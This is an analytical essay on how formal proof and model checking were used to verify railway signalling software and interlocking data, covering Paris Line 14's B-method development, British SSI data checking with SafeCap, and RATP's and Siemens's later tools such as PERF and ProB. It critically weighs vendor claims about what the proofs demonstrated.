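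Lecomte makes the vendor's claim that functional validation found no bugs after the proofs, but RATP's 110 anomalies came from function tests, which are part of functional validation. Both accounts can be true if the anomalies were in versions that Matra had not finished proving. Mentré recommends leaving proof until last, when the code has already passed tests and most of its bugs are gone. If Matra worked this way, the absence of bugs after the proof partly reflects the earlier testing.

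The two sides may also mean different things by a bug. For a tool vendor, the software is correct if it meets its formal specification. An operator who sees a train behave dangerously will record an anomaly even if the program followed its specification. Boulanger does not break the 110 down by cause, so the total doesn't show how many were mistakes that proof should have excluded. This leaves a narrower claim than the popular version. According to the vendor, nobody found any departure from the formal specification in the program after the proofs were complete.

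The statement about version 1.0 is more plausible than it sounds. The line gained new stations at its northern end in 2003 and at its southern end in 2007, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. Because Matra had separated the program from the data, each extension could in principle be handled by changing the tables without changing the program. RATP had found a great many errors in the tables, and the version number does not show how often the tables changed.

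### Errors in the prover's rules

Every proof on Line 14 also depended on Atelier B. Its prover consists of an inference engine and a database of rules. One rule might let the prover conclude a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c. If a rule is wrong, the prover can accept a false proof obligation, and the engineers will see no sign of it.

RATP knew about this danger. Lecomte reports that outside experts examined the prover, that a second prover, built for the purpose, verified most of the first one's mathematical rules, and that a committee proved the rest by hand. The developers also built a third, very small prover to check the second. He admits that Atelier B itself was not formally developed.

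Some errors still got through. By 2014 the prover had about 1,400 rules, and Siemens had added about 3,100 for its own projects. Mentré wrote that later studies had found 20 errors in 274 rules examined, or 7 per cent, which he described as minor. Some were mistakes in the manual proof of a correct rule, and others were missing restrictions on a rule's variables.

The second kind can be serious in principle. Take the true statement "every train is either stopped or moving". A badly written rule might split it into "this train is stopped, or every train is moving", which is false if this train is moving and another is stopped. The split is valid only if the first half of the statement is not about the train that "every" refers to, and a rule without that restriction would let the prover derive something false.

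According to Mentré, no such error had ever led the prover to accept a false obligation. He gives no reference for this or for the count of 20 faulty rules in 274, but he names the two programs that the studies used: Coq, which checks proofs, and Zenon, which searches for them. Siemens had built tools around both to verify its rule database, so the figure probably comes from that work. But the count rests on his message alone, and he does not say how the 274 rules were chosen, whether Line 14 had used any of the faulty ones, or how anyone established that no false obligation had been accepted. It would be wrong to apply the 7 per cent to all 4,500 rules or to assume that the unexamined ones were sound.

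The definition of B needed corrections too. *Why Would You Trust B?* (2009) describes a reconstruction of B's logic inside Coq, which took about six person-months and produced some 750 theorems and proofs. The reconstruction exposed gaps or confusions in Abrial's book defining the method, and the work included amendments to repair them. As part of a continuing effort to make B less dependent on a single prover, Bergeron and Trélat (2026) present a library that lets engineers prove Atelier B's obligations in Lean, a proof assistant developed separately by other people, where a bad rule in Atelier B would not affect the proof.

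### The 1998 software after the 2024 extension

In June 2024, extensions to Orly Airport in the south and Saint-Denis in the north doubled Line 14's length to 28 kilometres. Two days after Siemens announced that the work was complete, CLEARSY celebrated "over 25 years of reliability thanks to the B formal method" and wrote that the software first developed in B continued to keep the line safe.

Line 14 no longer runs on the software it opened with. RATP awarded Siemens a contract in 2018 to renew the automation, and the new system carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024. Siemens Mobility (2024) says it replaced the "26-year-old 'METEOR' system" with Trainguard MT CBTC. Siemens Mobility (2025) also lists Line 14 among the lines that run on its latest generation of train control.

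CLEARSY may have meant that the replacement was also developed with B, which is plausible because Lecomte wrote in 2009 that Siemens claimed to develop most of its safety-critical software that way. In that case, the 25 years cover two programs, and the new one had been in service for four months. The 1998 software's service record began in October 1998 and ended no later than February 2024.

### What 25 years without a known dangerous failure can show

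Suppose that the record is perfect and that nobody ever observed a dangerous failure of the 1998 software. If such failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have exceeded 95 per cent. Ruling out lower rates would have required more operating hours.

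The fleet grew from the 17 trains Abrial lists to the 35 Siemens gave for the existing line when it announced the 2018 contract. The calculation below generously assumes that every train ran 20 hours a day for the whole period of about 9,265 days.

| Fleet assumed throughout | Train-hours | 95% upper bound per hour | Multiple of the highest SIL 4 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 trains | 3.2 million | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 95 |
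| 35 trains | 6.5 million | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 |

The record of Line 14 is therefore compatible with a dangerous failure rate in the SIL 2 band, about fifty to a hundred times the SIL 4 maximum of 10⁻⁸ per hour. The software may have been better than that, but the record alone can't distinguish very good software from decent software. A system that failed dangerously at ten times the SIL 4 maximum would still have had a better than even chance of running for 6.5 million hours without such a failure.

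Demonstrating the SIL 4 rate would take 300 million train-hours without a dangerous failure, or about 1,200 years with 35 trains. Pooling the records of many lines would be quicker. Siemens Mobility counted 4,351 trains equipped with its CBTC products in 2024, and at 20 hours a day they would reach 300 million hours in a little over nine years. But those trains do not all run the same software, and each line has its own data, so hours on one system are weak evidence about another.

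Assuming a constant rate also makes the record look stronger than it is. Line 14's trains ran the same program over the same few kilometres thousands of times. A fault that needs an unusual combination of events could go undetected through all those runs and then appear when the line gets longer or the trains run closer together.

Finally, people can count only the failures they notice. If a controller had once set a train's limit 30 metres too far while the train was standing in a station, the failure would have been dangerous, but staff might never have noticed it. If they noticed only one dangerous failure in ten, the upper bound would be ten times higher, at 30/T. For the fleet of 35 trains, that is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

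## Solid State Interlocking data in Britain: early research and late use

On Line 14, Matra's engineers proved the program, and RATP checked the configuration data with separate tools. In Britain, researchers concentrated on proving the data for Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail developed in the 1980s with the suppliers Westinghouse and GEC General Signal. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes SSI as the predominant technology for computer-based interlockings on British main lines. Railways in Belgium, France, Australia and elsewhere also use it.

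The generic program in SSI is only about 20,000 bytes long, according to Morley's (1996) doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*. Three processors run identical copies and vote on every output, and the system disconnects a processor that the other two outvote. The program exchanges messages at least once a second with up to 63 trackside modules, which operate the points and signals and report where the trains are. The program's validators relied on structured analysis and extensive testing, and considered a correctness proof of the machine code intractable.

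Everything specific to a station is in the Geographic Data, a set of rules that signalling engineers write in a language designed for the purpose. The generic program reads and executes these rules. Iliasov and colleagues call the rules themselves a program because they consist of conditions and commands. British Rail's engineers wrote them partly from control tables, which list the conditions for clearing each signal. Morley reports that these tables are so hard to get right that some railways have stopped using them as specifications. The engineers then checked the rules by reading them and running many tests.

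### A rule with one check missing

The rules divide each route into sub-routes. A sub-route is the passage over one section of track in one direction. In an example from Morley's thesis, route 28 runs east over sections 4, 6 and 7, while route 95 runs west and ends with section 7. In simplified notation, the rule for route 28 is:

```
request for route 28:
  if    points 2 are free to go to reverse,
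        points 3 are free to go to normal,
        4-west is free, 7-west is free
  then  set route 28, move points 2 and 3,
        lock 4-east, 6-east, 7-east
```

"Normal" and "reverse" are the two positions of a set of points. The two routes use section 7 in opposite directions, so the safety property is:

not (7-west = locked and 7-east = locked)

Suppose the engineer leaves out the check that 7-west is free. The signaller has set route 95, which locks 7-west, and a westbound train has just passed signal 9 at the start of that route. When the signaller requests route 28, the remaining checks succeed, the interlocking locks 7-east as well, and the property no longer holds.

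Another rule controls the signal at the start of route 28. Morley explains that such a rule typically checks that the conflicting signals are red and that the track is empty as far as the next signal. Both checks may pass here, because signal 9 has returned to red behind the westbound train and the train hasn't reached section 7 yet. The signal for route 28 can therefore clear, and two trains then approach each other on the same track.

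A tester could easily miss this fault. If the tester requests route 28 and then route 95, the rule for route 95 blocks the second request because 7-east is locked. The fault appears only if the tester requests route 95 first.

### State explosion and inductive invariants

A model checker could find the fault by searching, but it runs into state explosion, because n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ conceivable states. At a million states a second, a computer would need 13 days to examine all the states of 40 variables and more than 36,000 years for 60. The SSI data sets that Iliasov and colleagues checked have 1,500 to 2,500 yes-or-no variables on average (2,000 would give a 603-digit number of states), plus 100 to 200 whole numbers.

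Many of the conceivable states can never occur, and symbolic model checkers handle large sets of states as single formulas instead of checking each one. Even so, *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier attempts failed on complex layouts.

Proving that the property is an inductive invariant avoids the search. As with the invariants in B, the prover takes one rule at a time and checks that it preserves the property. The complete rule for route 28 locks 7-east only if 7-west is free, and it does not change 7-west, so the property still holds whatever values the other 2,000 variables have. If the rule did not require 7-west to be free, the proof would fail, because the prover must consider a state in which 7-west is locked and 7-east is free. The property holds in that state, but the rule would violate it by locking 7-east.

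The number of proof obligations is the number of properties multiplied by the number of possible state changes. Iliasov and colleagues give typical figures of about 50 properties and 10,000 state changes, or about 500,000 obligations. Adding a yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, but it adds obligations only if engineers also write more rules. The language also makes proof easier because it has no loops and forbids recursion, so a tool can turn the data into a finite list of if-then statements.

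The drawback is that the prover also checks states that can never occur. The rule for route 28 locks 6-east without testing 6-west. Suppose an opposing route runs west over section 6 and then section 4. If 6-west were locked and 4-west free, the rule could still lock 6-east, leaving both directions of section 6 locked, so the prover reports a violation. That state cannot occur, because the interlocking locks 6-west and 4-west together and frees 6-west first as the train moves west, so 6-west is always free when 4-west is.

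Engineers routinely rely on such reasoning. According to Taylor and colleagues, British data generally test only the last sub-route of an opposing route, which saved processing power when it was scarce. To remove the false alarm, someone has to add a second property, "if 6-west is locked, then 4-west is locked", prove that every rule preserves it, and use it in the proof of the first. Taylor and colleagues call writing invariants perhaps the most intricate part of the work.

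### Research from 1991 to 2002

Morley (1991), in *Modelling British Rail's Interlocking Logic*, translated the Geographic Data for a simple signalling system into CCS, a process algebra, which is a notation for describing a system as separate processes that interact. He presented the translation as the first step of a safety demonstration and hoped that signalling engineers would eventually have a proof tool for their designs.

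By 1996 he had concluded that the model was too detailed to be much use for verifying data in general. In his thesis he instead used an argument of the kind described above, in which each rule must preserve the safety property. His prototype, built in a theorem prover for higher-order logic, carried out the proofs automatically. His experiments used simple sample data, although he also discussed some rules from a real station, Leamington Spa.

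Another result in the thesis deserves more attention than the prototype. Large layouts need several interlockings, so a route may begin in the area of one and end in the area of its neighbour. The first interlocking then has to send the second a message to lock the far end. Morley modelled this exchange and found what he called "moderately serious design flaws". The interlockings could set only part of the route, which can derail a train. He also proved that a simple change to the design would remove the problem with almost no loss of speed. British Rail was already installing the system, and because the flaws were in its design, perfect data for a single station would not have fixed them.

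Morley consulted Ian Mitchell of British Rail Research at the start, but his work proceeded separately from British Rail's own. He claimed that his results had already had "both direct and indirect influence" in the industry, but did not name a signalling scheme that had used them.

He was also unsure what SACEM had demonstrated. He repeated the story that it had saved the cost of a new line, but wrote that the evidence in Craigen and colleagues' survey "hardly convinces one" that proving program code brought tangible benefits.

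Other researchers worked on the same problem, including Simpson, Woodcock and Davies in *The Mechanical Verification of Solid State Interlocking Geographic Data* (1997), a Formal Methods Pacific conference paper. In 2002 Huber and King tried model checking. According to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), they modified an existing model checker, NuSMV, to read Geographic Data directly and used it to verify five vital safety properties.

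Cydney Minkowitz, an engineer at the supplier Alstom, reviewed this research in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models* (2019). The scale was still small. Huber and King had modelled only part of the data for one installation, and the 2015 study, which also used NuSMV, covered only one installation. Huber and King had trouble making the software fast enough and concluded that a checker built specially for SSI would work better.

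None of these publications identifies a live British scheme that relied on the proofs. Minkowitz describes the conventional process as independent manual checking, automatic checks on the compiled data, and simulation tests. The automatic checks confirmed that the data met the interlocking's operating limits, such as those on processing, but not that the rules were safe.

### Unsafe failures and Network Rail's demand

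The industry's interest grew after failures on site had left the railway in an unsafe state. Minkowitz attributes these failures to weaknesses in the conventional process. Every reported incident had the same root cause, a mistake in the conditions under which points are free to move. Those conditions normally require that no train is on the points and that no conflicting sub-route is locked. If an engineer leaves one out, the points may move under a train.

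Railway authorities were beginning to turn away from products based on SSI. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line infrastructure, required its data suppliers to use automatic tools to look for such errors, and asked both industry and universities for solutions. It found most of the proposals unconvincing. Some relied on automated tests that did not cover enough of the data. Others needed general-purpose theorem provers, translation into another notation, and specialists to run them, and Network Rail doubted they would be practical for large interlockings.

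Minkowitz doesn't say when the incidents happened or how many there were, and had an interest in presenting Alstom's own tool as the answer. But Alstom sells interlockings based on SSI, so an Alstom engineer had little to gain from inventing unsafe failures in them. Rail Business Daily's *Hitachi*, an article promoting a competing tool, also mentions faults that manual testing had missed and that reached service.

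Alstom's tool starts from one state of the interlocking and runs the relevant parts of the data on it. It repeats this on every new safe state until it reaches an unsafe state or has no states left to examine. This is close to model checking, but the tool first removes data that its built-in rules classify as irrelevant. For example, when checking for problems with points, it starts with the sub-routes free and assumes that someone has validated the start-up and release rules separately. If such an assumption is wrong, the tool could miss a dangerous state.

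The tool takes a few minutes to check all the points in an area of medium complexity, but a single set of points that allows several movements across a boundary between interlockings can take several days. Alstom demonstrated the tool on known errors, and Network Rail then contracted the company to check existing installations. Until then, Alstom had used it on British projects only for conditions related to moving points.

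Hitachi's tool generates tests automatically but does not produce proofs. The company applied it to data from incidents that Network Rail had issued warnings about, and the tool found the fault in every case. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Hitachi already knew from the warnings where to look.

### SafeCap

SafeCap grew out of research projects led by Newcastle University, and its developers include engineers from the consultancy SYSTRA Scott Lister. The tool reads the same Geographic Data that engineers write for the interlocking. Someone first enters the scheme plan, a diagram of the tracks and signals, and SafeCap turns the data into a list of possible state changes. An automatic prover then tests each change against each invariant. When a proof fails, the report shows the relevant rule and the part of the plan it concerns.

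One invariant requires every track section over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking commands the points to move. SafeCap checks that the data follow established signalling principles. The case for the principles themselves rests on expert review and long experience. The developers do not try to prove that trains can never collide. Iliasov and colleagues call such a proof, in the strictest sense, "almost hopeless", because drivers sometimes pass red signals and trains sometimes have to share a platform.

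The developers have published run times for two groups of data sets, an earlier one from trials and a later one from projects the team had recently completed.

| Data set | Published | Routes | State changes | Invariants | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PW | 2019 | 56 | 956 | 29 | 102 |
| O | 2019 | 118 | 2,322 | 29 | 141 |
| T | 2019 | 93 | 5,293 | 29 | 142 |
| N | 2019 | 220 | 221,151 | 29 | 192 |
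| Y | 2022 | 64 | 4,462 | 55 | 3 |
| X | 2022 | 140 | 11,078 | 55 | 37 |
| Z | 2022 | 190 | 112,560 | 55 | 265 |

Between the two groups, the developers replaced general-purpose provers with one they had built for SSI and also changed computers. The times are short enough that a project could repeat the check after every change to the data.

The developers say that the number of obligations grows linearly with the size of the system, which is true if size means the number of state changes. A signalling engineer would probably measure size in routes, and Z has three times as many routes as Y but 25 times as many state changes. Iliasov and colleagues attribute the difference to how engineers write the data, especially their use of deeply nested subroutines, and acknowledge that the elements of the layout are a poor guide to the effort of checking it.

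The computing time is also only part of the work. According to SYSTRA's *SafeCap*, a page describing the service, the whole process takes a couple of days per data set because people have to configure the tool and write a commentary on the results. Iliasov and colleagues compare minutes of automated analysis with weeks of manual checking. Comparing days with weeks would be fairer, and would still favour SafeCap.

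### Errors and false alarms

In the 2019 trials, SafeCap found all 14 known errors in five real layouts. Two were genuine mistakes that other checks had already found. The team planted the other twelve to test whether the tool would notice violations of particular signalling principles, so the trials provide little evidence about mistakes that no invariant covers. SYSTRA also claims that SafeCap found errors previously unknown to the people running the trials, including some that could have let points move under a train. The data sets containing these errors were not in operation.

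By early 2022, the team had checked 26 interlockings, six of them as trials and 20 for live commercial projects. Iliasov and colleagues sort the reported violations into four kinds but do not say how many of each they found:

- errors that engineers had to correct;
- vulnerabilities, which are harmless at present but could become dangerous if someone changed another part of the data;
- intentional departures from a principle, for example to let a train couple to another;
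- false alarms.

The vulnerabilities may be the most useful of these to a signalling engineer. In one case from the trials, an interlocking set and cancelled routes at the request of a neighbouring interlocking without making any safety checks. This was safe as long as the neighbour had made the checks, but an engineer who later changed the neighbour's data might not know that another interlocking depended on them.

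Iliasov and colleagues report that the prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 provable obligations. With 500,000 obligations, that could still mean up to 50 false alarms for one interlocking, and someone who knows signalling has to examine each of them. In 2019 the team had reported that tuning the prover was enough to rule out every false alarm seen until then. The later figure is more believable, and the developers had seen many more data sets by that point.

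A missed error would be worse than a false alarm and harder to count. SafeCap could miss an error if it misread the data language or if its prover accepted a false statement. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) addresses part of this risk. It uses Coq, the proof assistant that others had used to examine the rules of Atelier B, to justify how SafeCap derives its proof obligations. The team was still working on these foundations several years after the first commercial projects.

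SafeCap also relies on the equipment matching the data and the plan. Taylor and colleagues mention the 1988 Clapham rail crash as a warning about errors by designers and installers. They attribute the crash to a wiring fault in the interlocking, a kind of fault that checking the data cannot find.

### SafeCap's standing and the independent evidence

A cross-industry group led by Network Rail approved SafeCap for use on British signalling projects. Commercial work followed in response to a new industry requirement for automated verification. But suppliers still had to carry out their existing checks, and in 2022 SafeCap was an advisory tool that supplemented manual checking and testing. The developers were preparing a safety case, a documented argument that SafeCap could safely replace some of this work. Suppliers would decide whether to make that change.

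In *The SafeCap trajectory*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report that a large number of commercial projects led to many changes to SafeCap. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) then proposed separate sets of properties, which they call dialects, for the different kinds of check that their commercial deployment needed, so SafeCap was still in use in 2025. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any supplier has replaced manual checks or tests with SafeCap.

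Almost all of this comes from people who develop or sell the tool. Taylor worked for SYSTRA when he co-wrote the 2019 and 2022 papers, and by 2022 Iliasov and Romanovsky were at a company called The Formal Route. An article on SafeCap in the trade magazine Rail Engineer is nearly identical in wording to SYSTRA's page, so it adds no independent support. The forecasts of savings come from the same group. Taylor and colleagues expected early use to save 5 to 10 per cent of data development costs and "several months" of delivery time, while the forecast in slides from Newcastle University (2019) was one to three months.

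Network Rail's approval is better evidence, since an infrastructure manager has reason to be careful about what it accepts. But the published reports of that approval come from the developers and do not give the reasons for it. Minkowitz independently confirms that Network Rail wanted automated checks and that bad data had caused unsafe failures, but gives no results for SafeCap. An outsider would learn most from a trial in which someone else planted the errors and kept them secret from the team.

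### A success dated too early

Morley published his translation in 1991, and SafeCap's commercial projects began around 2020. Alstom's tool checked Network Rail's installations somewhat earlier, but for only one kind of error. Citing the papers of the 1990s as an industrial success therefore dates that success more than twenty years too early. Those papers showed that researchers could translate the data and prove properties of small examples. British Rail may have made some use of its own research without publishing it, but proof was not part of the conventional process that Minkowitz describes.

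The delay had more than one cause. Morley's thesis already contained the central idea of checking that each rule preserves a property. Turning that idea into a service required a prover that could handle hundreds of thousands of obligations, invariants that matched the shortcuts in real data, and reports that signalling engineers could read. It also required a customer who insisted on automatic checks, and Network Rail did so after unsafe failures had shown that the existing checks were not enough. Even in 2022, Iliasov and colleagues described industrial use of formal methods in railways as "scarce" and mostly limited to relatively simple interlockings on metros and other urban lines.

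SSI is therefore a poor showcase for formal methods in the 1990s but a reasonable one in the 2020s, when live projects ran suppliers' real data through a prover. Its history also counts against the strongest claim about formal proof, that it is the reason railways are safe. For most of SSI's life, Britain ran main-line trains on data that people had checked by reading and testing. Some dangerous mistakes got through, but the network kept operating without formal proof.

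## Later projects and the limits of what was proved

Siemens, which had taken over Matra Transport, used the Line 14 approach again for CDGVAL, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the safety software ran to 183,000 lines of B and produced 43,610 proof obligations, of which 3.3 per cent, or about 1,440, needed manual work. That was a third fewer than on Line 14, although the program was more than 50 per cent larger. The engineers again skipped unit tests but kept integration and system tests.

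Automatic refinement probably explains part of the improvement. Siemens developed tools that carry out refinement steps by rule, such as replacing metres with blocks in the Line 14 example. Steps that follow the same rule lead to similar obligations, which an automatic prover can handle in similar ways. The tools also make the program longer, so people did not write all 183,000 lines themselves.

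The next large project was on the Canarsie Line of the New York City Subway, the first full CBTC installation in the United States. Siemens based the system on the framework it had built for Line 14 and again wrote all the safety-critical software in B. The railway was harder to control because trains with and without CBTC equipment shared the tracks. Ter Beek and colleagues report that Siemens's team at first saw the formal method as an extra burden but concluded that the whole development, from specification to certification, cost less than a conventional one.

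Siemens gives no figures to support its conclusion, and by then it already had the tools, trained staff and earlier B models that a supplier starting from nothing would have to pay for. Roissy and Canarsie show that the team behind Line 14 could repeat its success, even for a foreign operator on a more complicated line, but they are little evidence of how another team would do.

### What Alstom proved on Urbalis 400

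Alstom, the other large supplier that used B, has the most impressive figure in the railway record. Ter Beek and colleagues write that its CBTC system, Urbalis 400, is in use on over 100 lines worldwide. They mention it as an extension of the B method to international products, so a reader could easily conclude that Alstom has proved the software of 100 metros.

They describe a B development only for the zone controller, the trackside computer that tracks the trains in its area and calculates how far each may go. Alstom proved that the controller's code conforms to its specification. The same history says that Alstom also used Simulink and Stateflow, graphical tools for designing and simulating control software, but does not specify for which parts of the system. So B was used for at least the zone controller, but it is unclear how much of the on-board software was proved.

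A hundred lines can also come from fewer than a hundred developments. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012) explain in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* that the main suppliers of B software base it on products and reuse existing models as much as possible. An engineer can prove a generic controller once and install it in many cities with different data. This sensibly spreads the cost of proof, but an estimate of how often proof projects succeed should count the controller once, plus any versions that needed substantial new proofs.

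### RATP's tenders and proof after development

When RATP began renewing its metro lines, its tenders had to accept any alternative to B, the method used for Line 14's software, if the bidder could demonstrate equivalent proving power. Some suppliers chose SCADE, a graphical design tool that generates code, or Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions. Bonvoisin calls these approaches semi-formal because they rest on mathematical models and allow some automatic checks, but don't include proof.

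This doesn't fit well with the claim that Line 14 convinced the industry. Some of RATP's suppliers still preferred to work differently, even though RATP had paid for B's main tool, used it on a famous project and was about to place large orders. They may have had good reasons, such as existing products and staff trained in other tools. But if B had clearly been cheaper and better for everyone, suppliers should have needed less encouragement to use it.

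RATP responded by applying proof to software that its suppliers had developed without it. It obtained a tool chain called Prover Certifier, which combines model checking with proof by induction, and gave it to two suppliers. Ansaldo used it on the zone controller of line 3, and Thales used it on the computer-based interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. The suppliers kept their usual development processes. The proof was retrospective, as on SACEM, but used an automatic prover instead of handwritten assertions.

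The induction in such tools can use more than one previous step. Suppose an interlocking program has two yes-or-no variables, "pending" and "release", and must keep "release" false while a train stands on the points. Both variables start as false, and in each cycle the program copies "pending" into "release" and leaves "pending" unchanged. An ordinary induction proof must cover a state in which "release" is false and "pending" is true. The next cycle would make "release" true, so the proof fails, even though the program can never reach that state.

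Two-step induction assumes that "release" was false in two successive cycles. If "pending" had been true in the first, the program would have made "release" true in the second. So "pending" was false, and because it never changes, "release" stays false in the third cycle as well. The tool checks the program's first two cycles separately. This proof doesn't need a person to supply the extra invariant "pending is always false", the kind of statement that made checking British interlocking data so laborious. Some properties need many more steps, or still need a person to supply an invariant.

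### PERF and the faults it found

From 2010, RATP carried out such proofs itself, with a method it named PERF. A translator turns the supplier's source code into a formal model. RATP's engineers add the safety requirements and a model of the surroundings, including assumptions about how the track equipment behaves. A proof engine then tries to prove the requirements. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which the engineers trace back to the software. RATP first applied PERF to the on-board controller of line 5 and the CBTC system of line 13, independently of the suppliers' own validation.

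Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP used PERF, it revealed unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed, in time to correct them before the systems entered service. If this is right, it may be the best evidence for proof in the whole railway record. The faults came from several products, not from one unusual project as on SACEM, and RATP's engineers did not need the method's inventor to find them.

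Bonvoisin also doesn't say how many bugs there were or what they could have caused. He heads the division responsible for safety at the company that developed PERF. The comparison with testing has the same bias as on SACEM, because proof was again applied last. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for suppliers, because software that had passed their validation still contained dangerous faults.

Bonvoisin's other well-known figure is a reduction of roughly 25 per cent in validation work when RATP replaced validation tests with retrospective proof. He adds in a footnote that the first use of PERF on a system costs about as much as conventional validation, mainly because engineers must adapt the tools to the supplier's development process. Later changes are much cheaper to check. The saving must therefore come largely from repeated use on the same system, and it applies only to validation.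 If validation made up 40 per cent of a project's cost, saving a quarter of it would reduce the total by 10 per cent. Bonvoisin does not say how many projects the figure is based on, and RATP also used PERF for outside clients, so it had a service to promote.

### Interlocking checks as routine work

The tools RATP gave its suppliers became part of a wider market for checking interlockings. RATP and Prover Technology first tried Prover Technology's tool, Prover Certifier, in 2009 on Paris line 3bis, in parallel with ordinary testing. It then went into production use on the lines where Thales was supplying interlockings. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014) describes the process that Thales and RATP used. It centres on the interlocking module, the operational core of the signalling system, and covers both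 normal running and operation with failed equipment.

Ter Beek and colleagues write that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now use model checking on interlockings routinely. Signalling engineers often don't have to write any formulas. They describe the track layout and the routes in terms they already know, and the tool generates the model and the safety properties. Commercial use extends well beyond Paris:

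| Tool | Company | Examples of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prover iLock Verifier | Prover Technology | Stockholm Metro, Norwegian railways, Network Rail, New York City Transit, Canadian Pacific |
| S3 | Systerel | Alstom interlockings in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara; a Swedish project with Ansaldo; new SNCF interlockings from Hitachi and Thales |
| Prover Certifier | Prover Technology | Interlockings on several Paris metro lines |

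Together with SafeCap in Britain, this is strong evidence that automatic proof of interlockings is an established service, but weaker evidence of how common it is. A list of customers doesn't show what share of their interlockings they check. The history also credits Arne Borälv, Nicolas Breton and Véronique Delebarre for information on the tools at Prover Technology, Systerel and SafeRiver respectively. Vendors know their customers best, but they are unlikely to mention those who stopped buying.

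One Paris programme also suggests that adoption took longer than planned. In 2016 RATP was about to open the first interlocking of its new relay-based PHPI design, using traditional validation. Bonvoisin expected the full concept, including safety validation by formal proof, to be first deployed by 2019. Ter Beek and colleagues date the use of S3 on the PHPI family to 2024–2026. RATP may have used another prover in between, or the later dates may refer to a further batch, but the published record contains no PHPI proof from around 2019.

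### Why theorem provers struggled with data

Proving a generic controller leaves its assumptions about the data of each line to be checked. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, Siemens had about 300 such assumptions, according to Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. One of them required every set of points to have exactly one default position. In the data for one section there were 11 sets of points, numbered 0 to 10, and three permitted positions, numbered 0 to 2. Points 3 and 7 had the value 1 and all the others had the value 0:

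0→0, 1→0, 2→0, 3→1, 4→0, 5→0, 6→0, 7→1, 8→0, 9→0, 10→0

Anyone can check this by reading along the row to see that each number from 0 to 10 appears once on the left and every value on the right lies between 0 and 2. Atelier B instead tried to derive the property by applying general rules of logic. Many of those rules copy parts of the formula, and when the formula contains a table with thousands of entries, the copies fill the computer's memory. At San Juan, Atelier B could not check 80 of the assumptions, so people at Siemens checked them by hand with large paper spreadsheets, which took about a month of one person's work.

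Lecomte and colleagues write that manually validating 100,000 items of data against 200 rules usually took more than six months. RATP's program for checking the Line 14 data had grown to more than 300,000 lines of C++ and was too hard to adapt to other metro lines.

RATP therefore turned to OVADO, a tool that keeps the rules separate from the program that evaluates them, so engineers can change a rule without changing the tool. They write each rule in the language of B, and OVADO calculates whether the data satisfy it. In an early trial on data for line 13, it processed 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes. RATP later used it for the CBTC data of lines 1, 3, 5 and 9. OVADO checks that the data obey the safety rules and that the supplier's tools have correctly converted them into the form stored in the equipment.

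Siemens chose ProB, a model checker and constraint solver from the University of Düsseldorf. Here ProB calculated the values in the tables and evaluated every formula, much as a person would with the row above. This didn't require searching through the states of a running system.

### Three errors planted and four found

A popular story about ProB concerns a test with deliberately corrupted data. Ter Beek and colleagues write that Siemens expected the tool to find three errors, but it found four, and the extra one was a real defect that manual review had missed. They tell the story in connection with five projects, including Paris lines 1 and 14 and the Roissy shuttle, but do not say which one supplied the data.

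The researchers who adapted ProB give a different account of its first trial. Siemens sent them the San Juan models in July 2008 without mentioning that the data contained errors. In December ProB reported four false formulas, and the researchers at first suspected a bug in their own tool. But the data was wrong, and the four errors were exactly those Siemens had already found by hand.

One of the four is an example of such an error. Judging by the French variable names, the data classified track section 19 as containing points, but none of the entries for individual points listed that section. A program that used those entries to keep points locked under a train might not detect a train on section 19.

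Leuschel and colleagues report the later projects as follows:

| Data | B files | Assertions checked | Result compared with Siemens's existing process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Juan, main trial | 79 | about 300 | The same four errors |
| Paris line 1, first component | 74 | 2,024 | The same 12 problems, no false alarms |
| São Paulo line 4 | 210 | over 2,500 | Some errors that the existing process had missed |

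By their account, ProB first found something new at São Paulo. Siemens had turned to them in March 2010, two months before the line opened, because neither Atelier B nor Siemens's own staff could validate one crucial property. Leuschel validated it with ProB in about a day.

The planted errors may have belonged to a separate test, or the four San Juan errors may have become "three plus one" as people retold the story. Even if every detail were right, the story would prove little. If a tool detects each error with probability p, it finds all three planted errors with probability p³, which is still 5 per cent when p is only 0.37. Three successes are therefore compatible with a tool that misses more than half of all errors. The fourth error, which nobody had planted, is better evidence that the tool is useful, but nobody knows how many others remained.

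The errors a data checker misses also depend on its rules. It evaluates every rule on every item, so it should find any error that breaks a rule and will miss the rest. The blind trial at San Juan is therefore more informative than the planted errors. The researchers did not know what to look for, and the rules came from the existing B models, so nobody had chosen them to expose particular mistakes.

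### Trusting the checker

Engineers were replacing manual checks with formal ones, but ProB could itself be wrong, and the dangerous mistake would be to mark a false property as true. At the time of these trials, Siemens could not yet rely on ProB for SIL 4 systems. The company asked for a list of every part of ProB that could cause such a mistake, complete test coverage of those parts, and a validation report. Engineers' trust in ProB depended largely on testing. It had more than 1,000 handwritten unit tests and 220 regression tests, which repeat earlier tasks to check that old bugs have not returned. ProB also evaluated each formula and its negation to catch meaningless expressions, such as a division by zero.

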